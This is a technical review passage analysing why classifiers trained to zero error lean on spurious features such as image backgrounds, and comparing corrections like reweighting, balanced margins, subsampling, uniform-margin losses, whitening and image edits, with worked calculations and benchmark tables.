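Both effects appear in the two-dimensional example. If a tenth of the training points are exceptions, and gradient descent reduces the exponential loss in very small steps from zero weights, then by our calculation the classifier gets a typical cow on sand wrong from the first step. With equal weight on both groups, it gets the cow right at first, but the geometric skew makes it get the cow wrong once the training loss has fallen from 1 to about 0.11.

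This fits the failure of Sagawa and colleagues' largest models, which they trained with equal weight on all groups. Earlier work had found that reweighting improved strongly regularised networks but not those that reached zero training error.

### Weight decay

Nagarajan and colleagues also suggest weight decay, a penalty on the squared norm, because it can make convergence to the max-margin classifier exponentially faster. This helps only if the max-margin classifier is sound. In the two-dimensional example it is not, so faster convergence means reaching the wrong classifier sooner.

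Even on the four-point dataset, a fixed penalty brings little benefit by our calculation. With a penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖², the exponential loss and B = 1, the majority margin m₁ and the minority margin m₂ settle where

m₁·e^(m₁) = 2p/λ and m₂·e^(m₂) = 2(1 − p)/λ.

Weight decay makes the weights converge, but they end up near the max-margin direction only if the penalty is extremely small. For p = 0.9 and λ = 0.001, the spurious weight ends up at 0.19 times the core weight, compared with 0.17 after training without a penalty until t = 1,000. Reducing λ to 10⁻⁶ lowers the ratio to 0.09, but a ratio of 0.01 would require λ below 10⁻⁴⁹.

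Strong weight decay may help for the opposite reason. Puli and colleagues found that changing the learning rate and weight decay shifted the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training on CelebA by more than 20 points. The best run used larger values, and its chosen network had a loss of about 0.4 on both the majority and the exceptions. They suggest that unstable optimisation kept the network from maximising its margins. But Barsbey and colleagues' results on learning rates show that similar losses in the two groups don't always explain a network's robustness.

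### Larger margins for the exceptions

Changing the margin constraints can correct a geometric skew. Nagarajan and colleagues propose a balanced max-margin classifier, which multiplies the margins of exceptions by a constant c below 1 before taking the smallest margin. In minimum-norm form, majority points still need a margin of 1, but exceptions need a margin of 1/c.

For m = 5, the two constraints become w_c + s ≥ 1 and 5w_c − s ≥ 1/c. The table shows the solutions for B = 2.

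| c | Margin required of exceptions | Core weight | Spurious contribution, s | Margin of a typical cow on sand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | −0.33 |
| 1/2 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 3 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1/5 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1/10 | 10 | 1.83 | −0.83 | 2.67 |

At c = 1/5, the spurious weight is exactly zero. The exceptions are five times as far from the core-only boundary, so requiring five times the margin for them makes both groups equally hard to fit.

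Nagarajan and colleagues call for a "sufficiently small" c, but the last row shows that c can be too small. The classifier then treats grass as evidence against a cow and misclassifies cows on grass whose core distance is below 0.45. The right value depends on how hard each group is to fit with core features alone, which is difficult to measure when the spurious feature cannot be removed. In practice, c has to be tuned on validation data.

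Gradient descent can reach such a classifier if the loss contains the right factor. According to Behnia, Wang and Thrampoulidis (2022), in *On how to avoid exacerbating spurious correlations when models are overparameterized*, Kini and colleagues (2021) proposed the vector-scaling loss, which for a point with a given margin in group g is

ω_g · log(1 + e^(−Δ_g·margin + ι_g)).

Like ordinary reweighting, the weight ω_g and the additive term ι_g do not affect the limit of training. The factor Δ_g changes the limit because it multiplies the margin, so its effect grows as the margin grows. Kini and colleagues showed that gradient descent converges to the direction of the shortest w for which Δ_g times the margin is at least 1 on every training point. If Δ is 1 for the majority and c for the exceptions, this is the balanced max-margin classifier.

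Behnia and colleagues follow gradient descent on an exponential version of this loss step by step. In their data, the label determines the centre of the core features, the spurious attribute determines the centre of the spurious features, and every coordinate has Gaussian noise. They set Δ roughly proportional to each group's share of the training set. If the core features are at least as strong as the spurious ones, the worst-group error is then at most

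Q(c₁·R/√d),

where Q(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds x, R is the sum of the squared lengths of the core and spurious centres, d is the number of dimensions and c₁ is a constant. The error therefore vanishes if R grows faster than √d. The proof needs a dimension that grows somewhat faster than the square of the sample size, which Behnia and colleagues consider stricter than necessary.

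They also prove that without the factor Δ, no choice of weights and additive terms prevents failure when exceptions are rare enough and both kinds of features are equally strong. They compare the two results in a case where the training set would have fewer than one exception, but the same contrast holds when the number of exceptions grows. In simulations with 200 training points, the worst-group error fell almost to zero as the dimension grew when Δ differed between the groups, but did not fall when Δ was the same for both.

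### Subsampling the majority

Discarding majority points changes the max-margin classifier if some of them were support vectors. In image data, fitting a small random sample of the majority usually requires a smaller norm than fitting the whole majority, closer to the norm needed to fit the exceptions.

Sagawa and colleagues found that subsampling worked much better than reweighting for large models. A large model trained on less than 5% of the data did about as well, on average and on the worst group, as a small model trained on all of it. Subsampling leaves so little data because the smallest groups are tiny. Waterbirds has only 56 training images of waterbirds on land, so four equal groups would leave 224 of its 4,795 images.

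The cost is that a large model can overfit such a small set. We can compare the corrections in our earlier model with orthogonal noise vectors, which had 900 majority points, 100 exceptions, B = 10 and noise spread over 20,000 coordinates. In that model, the spurious contribution is zero if the margin required of exceptions is

n₁(R + 2n₂)/(n₂(R + 2n₁)),

where n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes and R is again the squared length of a noise vector, here 2,000. This gives 5.2. If R is very large, so that memorising points costs almost nothing, it approaches n₁/n₂ = 9, which is the ratio that Behnia and colleagues' choice of Δ would give.

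| Correction | Core contribution | Spurious contribution | Errors on new majority points | Errors on new exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, or reweighting | 0.16 | 0.66 | almost none | almost all |
| Keeping only 100 majority points | 0.09 | 0 | 16% | 16% |
| Requiring a margin of 5.2 for exceptions | 0.47 | 0 | 9% | 9% |

Subsampling removes the spurious weight but raises the average error from about 10% to 16%. Sagawa and colleagues describe a similar tension between using large models and using all the data. Requiring larger margins avoids the increase in error in this model because all 1,000 points still contribute to the core weight.

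### Uniform margins

Puli and colleagues observe that an exact core feature can give every training point the same margin. But the max-margin criterion requires only a minimum margin, so majority points can have larger margins than exceptions.

Their Theorem 2 covers the same kind of data as their failure theorem. If there are fewer dimensions than training points, a classifier with equal positive margins on all training points must put all its weight on the core feature. The core-only classifier satisfies the equal-margin equations, and random noise makes these equations independent, so it is the only solution. The training set also needs at least one exception, a condition missing from the theorem's statement.

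To produce nearly uniform margins, the researchers use losses that fall as a margin grows to some target and rise beyond it:

- The damped loss applies the logistic loss to m(1 − σ(m/T)), where m is the margin, σ is the logistic function and T is a constant. It is lowest at a margin of about 1.28T. (The paper gives 0.278T, which is the value of the damped expression at that margin.)
- The stitched loss follows the logistic loss up to a margin u and then runs back up as its mirror image.
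- Two others add a penalty to the logistic loss, either λ·log(1 + m²) or λm². The squared penalty is an earlier method called spectral decoupling.

These losses also correct a statistical skew. In the four-point dataset, both groups reach their lowest loss at the same finite margin for any p, so the spurious weight goes to zero without the logarithmic delay. This may be why the damped loss reached nearly perfect test accuracy in Puli and colleagues' linear experiment, where ordinary training was probably still far from its limit.

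They compared the four losses with ordinary training and two methods that infer the groups from a first network's behaviour. Just Train Twice gives more weight to examples the first network misclassified, and Correct-n-Contrast trains a second network to represent examples of the same class similarly across the inferred groups. Each cell of the table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, first for settings chosen with group labels in the validation data, then for settings chosen without them.

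| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.8 / 57.5 | 70.8 / 69.1 | 60.1 / 60.7 |
| Just Train Twice | 75.2 / 53.3 | 71.7 / 71.7 | 69.9 / 53.4 |
| Correct-n-Contrast | 81.1 / 67.8 | 68.0 / 60.0 | 68.8 / 61.4 |
| Damped loss | 79.4 / 70.8 | 78.6 / 74.8 | 69.6 / 65.6 |
| Stitched loss | 81.1 / 76.7 | 75.9 / 74.5 | 67.8 / 66.0 |
| Logarithmic penalty | 82.8 / 74.2 | 78.2 / 77.9 | 68.4 / 66.8 |
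| Squared penalty | 81.4 / 70.3 | 80.5 / 78.7 | 69.9 / 67.8 |

The four losses beat ordinary training on every dataset, and their lead over the two inference methods is clearest without group labels. Each figure averages only two runs, and some vary a lot between runs. The standard deviation for ordinary training on CelebA is 9.4 points.

Theorem 2 does not explain these gains, because the networks can fit their training sets in many ways. With more dimensions than points, many classifiers have uniform margins, including some that use the spurious feature. Puli and colleagues note that another criterion, such as weight decay, must then determine which of them is learned.

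### Whitening

Whitening transforms the inputs to have mean zero, a variance of 1 in every direction and no correlations between directions. Holstege and colleagues use it to remove the max-margin classifier's bias toward high-variance directions, so the scale of the spurious feature no longer matters.

It also changes how the classifier treats large margins. The squared norm in whitened coordinates is the variance of the scores, which for centred data equals the sum of the squared margins divided by n − 1. After whitening, the max-margin problem is therefore to minimise

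margin₁² + margin₂² + … + margin_n²

while keeping every margin at 1 or more. This penalises margins that are larger than necessary, so the solution has uniform margins whenever they are possible. With an exact core feature and fewer dimensions than points, it uses only the core feature, by Puli and colleagues' Theorem 2.

Holstege and colleagues' own Theorem 1 covers data with more noise coordinates than training points, where both numbers grow in proportion. The core and spurious features both have noise, with variance σ² before the spurious feature is scaled up. If ρ = 2p − 1, the contributions of the two features after whitening converge to

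core: (1 + σ² − ρ²)/((1 + σ²)² − ρ²),

spurious: ρσ²/((1 + σ²)² − ρ²).

For p = 0.9 and σ = 0.1, the core and spurious weights are 0.97 and 0.02, whatever the spurious scale. For σ = 1, they are 0.40 and 0.24. The formulas give the least-squares weights for predicting the label from the two features with unlimited data, so whitening keeps the spurious weight that improves prediction when the core feature is noisy.

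In a simulation with 1,000 points and σ = 0.1, whitening gave nearly perfect worst-group accuracy when there were fewer noise coordinates than points, and still did much better than ordinary training when there were more. Plain whitening did poorly when the two numbers were about equal, because it greatly scaled up some directions with almost no variance. Holstege and colleagues therefore normally use a corrected estimate of the variances.

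Holstege and colleagues then fitted linear probes to fine-tuned networks. On Waterbirds, whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points over no preprocessing and by 23.6 points over scaling each coordinate separately. It also helped on CelebA. The difference was not significant on MultiNLI, where the task is to judge how two sentences relate and the spurious feature is the presence of negation words. They suggest that negation may not be a high-variance feature and may be partly necessary for the task.

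### When uniform margins do not help

In the two-dimensional example with m = 5 and B = 2, both weights are 1/3, and the majority and the exceptions each have a margin of 1. No other direction gives equal margins, so by our calculation neither whitening nor the losses of Puli and colleagues would change the classifier, which would still misclassify a typical cow on sand.

Whitening makes this example worse when the spurious feature is smaller. At B = 0.5, the ordinary max-margin classifier has a core contribution of 0.8 and a spurious contribution of 0.2, so it gives a typical cow on sand a margin of 0.6. The exceptions in the training set have margins of 3.8. Whitening penalises these as unnecessarily large and brings them down to 1 by moving weight from the core feature to the background, which lowers the typical cow's margin to −1/3.

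Uniform margins can also fail to prevent memorisation. With enough noise coordinates, plain whitening selects the shortest weight vector that gives every training point a margin of exactly 1, as a step in the proof of Holstege and colleagues' theorem shows. In our model with orthogonal noise, the ordinary max-margin classifier is already that vector, so plain whitening leaves the spurious contribution at 0.66. The theorem gives a better result because the length of each noise vector stays fixed as the number of points grows, so using the core feature eventually takes less weight than memorising the points. This calculation does not apply to Holstege and colleagues' corrected variance estimate.

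Whitening and uniform-margin losses therefore correct for feature scale and, under some conditions, for memorisation through noise. Requiring larger margins for the exceptions corrects for unequal distances from the core-only boundary, which whitening and uniform-margin losses do not.

### A preference that survives margin control

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) provides another reason to doubt that controlling margins is enough. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) measures how much a gradient step on one example changes a network's output on another. Its eigenfunctions are output patterns that a very wide network trained with squared error learns separately, each at a speed proportional to its eigenvalue.

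They analyse a linear network on Gaussian clusters, where majority clusters contain most of the data. The eigenfunctions are directions in the input space, and directions towards larger clusters have larger eigenvalues, so the network learns them first. The preference can also remain after training. If the cluster centres are orthogonal and have length 1, squared error gives the direction of a cluster with share π of the data a weight of

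π/(π + v),

where v is the average variance within clusters. For shares of 0.45 and 0.05, both weights are 1 when v = 0, but they are 0.82 and 0.33 when v = 0.1.

Lim and colleagues prove that a very strong squared-margin penalty gives the same decision boundary as squared error. The penalty keeps all margins near zero, where the logistic loss is almost a straight line with slope −1/2. Adding (λ/2)m² to this line gives a squared error with a target margin of 1/(2λ), and the size of the target does not affect the direction of the weights. This form of margin control therefore does not remove the preference for majority clusters.

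The spurious contribution remains because points vary within each cluster. For the four-point dataset with B = 1 and Gaussian noise around each point, squared error gives the same contributions as the whitening theorem. Without noise, the spurious contribution is zero. Lim and colleagues have thus found a limit of margin control when features are noisy, which does not contradict Puli and colleagues' theorem for an exact core feature.

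They also trained a ResNet-18 on Waterbirds and CelebA and measured how well different labellings aligned with the top eigenfunctions. Labels based on the spurious feature aligned better than the true labels. However, they had chosen those labels by looking at the network's predictions, so some agreement was likely.

### Edits that cover only some spurious features

Another approach is to edit the training images, for example by replacing backgrounds at random. If every animal in the two-dimensional example appears on both backgrounds, the margin constraints include w_c + s ≥ 1 and w_c − s ≥ 1, so the spurious weight is zero. Such edits counter every cause discussed here that depends on the background's relation to the label.

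In practice, edits usually cover only some of the spurious features. Alavi considers a max-margin classifier in a setting where every uncovered spurious feature matches the label throughout training. The edits remove all weight from the covered features. The classifier is then right for every combination of reversed spurious features exactly when

(core size)² > the sum of (spurious size)² over the uncovered features.

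In the earlier example, the squared sizes were 4 for the core feature and 5 and 2 for the spurious ones. Covering the larger spurious feature is enough, because the core feature's 4 is greater than the remaining 2. Covering only the smaller one is not enough, because the remaining 5 is greater than 4. Covering the largest spurious features first gives a complete correction with the fewest features covered.

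Automatic editing tools sometimes change the animal as well, but the image keeps its old label. A single such error can make the max-margin classifier ignore the core feature. Suppose the uncovered spurious features together contribute u, and the core feature, scaled to size 1, has weight w_c. The correct examples require u + w_c ≥ 1, and the faulty one requires u − w_c ≥ 1. Averaging these constraints gives u ≥ 1, and the shortest weight vector that satisfies both has w_c = 0. One cow on sand has the same effect on the background feature in the four-point dataset. In a simulation with 1,000 points, worst-group accuracy fell to zero after 873 gradient steps. Adding one genuine example in which an uncovered spurious feature disagrees with the label restores some of the core feature's weight.

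When the features are noisy and logistic regression has unlimited data, the classifier tolerates more faulty edits. Let q be the probability that the core feature matches the label, and r the probability that the label is right if we judge only by uncovered spurious features that all agree. The share of faulty edits must stay below

(q − r)/(2q − 1).

For q = 0.99 and one uncovered feature that is right 95% of the time, the limit is about 4%. With two such features, r is 0.997 and no share is low enough. With full coverage, r is 0.5 and the limit is 50%.

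Alavi also tested a procedure that uses a network's mistakes to decide which features to edit. On Waterbirds and UrbanCars, the procedure beat methods that use group labels when it had a library of exact edits to choose from. With automatically generated edits, it beat ordinary training on five of six benchmarks but did worse than with exact edits.

### Which corrections need group labels

Many of these methods require each example to be labeled with its spurious feature, and people can do that only if they already know what the feature is.

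| Correction | What it corrects | Group labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting or copying exceptions | Statistical skew | For all training points |
| Weight decay | Slow convergence, if the penalty is tiny | None |
| Larger margins for exceptions | Geometric skew, memorisation | For all training points |
| Subsampling the majority | Both skews, memorisation | For all training points |
| Uniform-margin losses | Statistical skew, some memorisation | None for training, but validation labels help with settings |
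| Whitening | Large spurious scale, some memorisation | None |
| Random edits | All causes that involve the edited feature | None, but the edits must preserve the label |

Using larger margins requires knowing only whether each training point is an exception. The classifier needs no group information at test time. Self-training, which addresses a lack of variety in the training data, instead requires unlabelled examples and a way to remove the spurious feature.

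Some methods use group labels only in a smaller validation set. Deep feature reweighting, for instance, fits a new last layer to equal numbers of validation examples from each group. Holstege and colleagues found that whitening the representations first improved the method's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds but made no significant difference on CelebA or MultiNLI.
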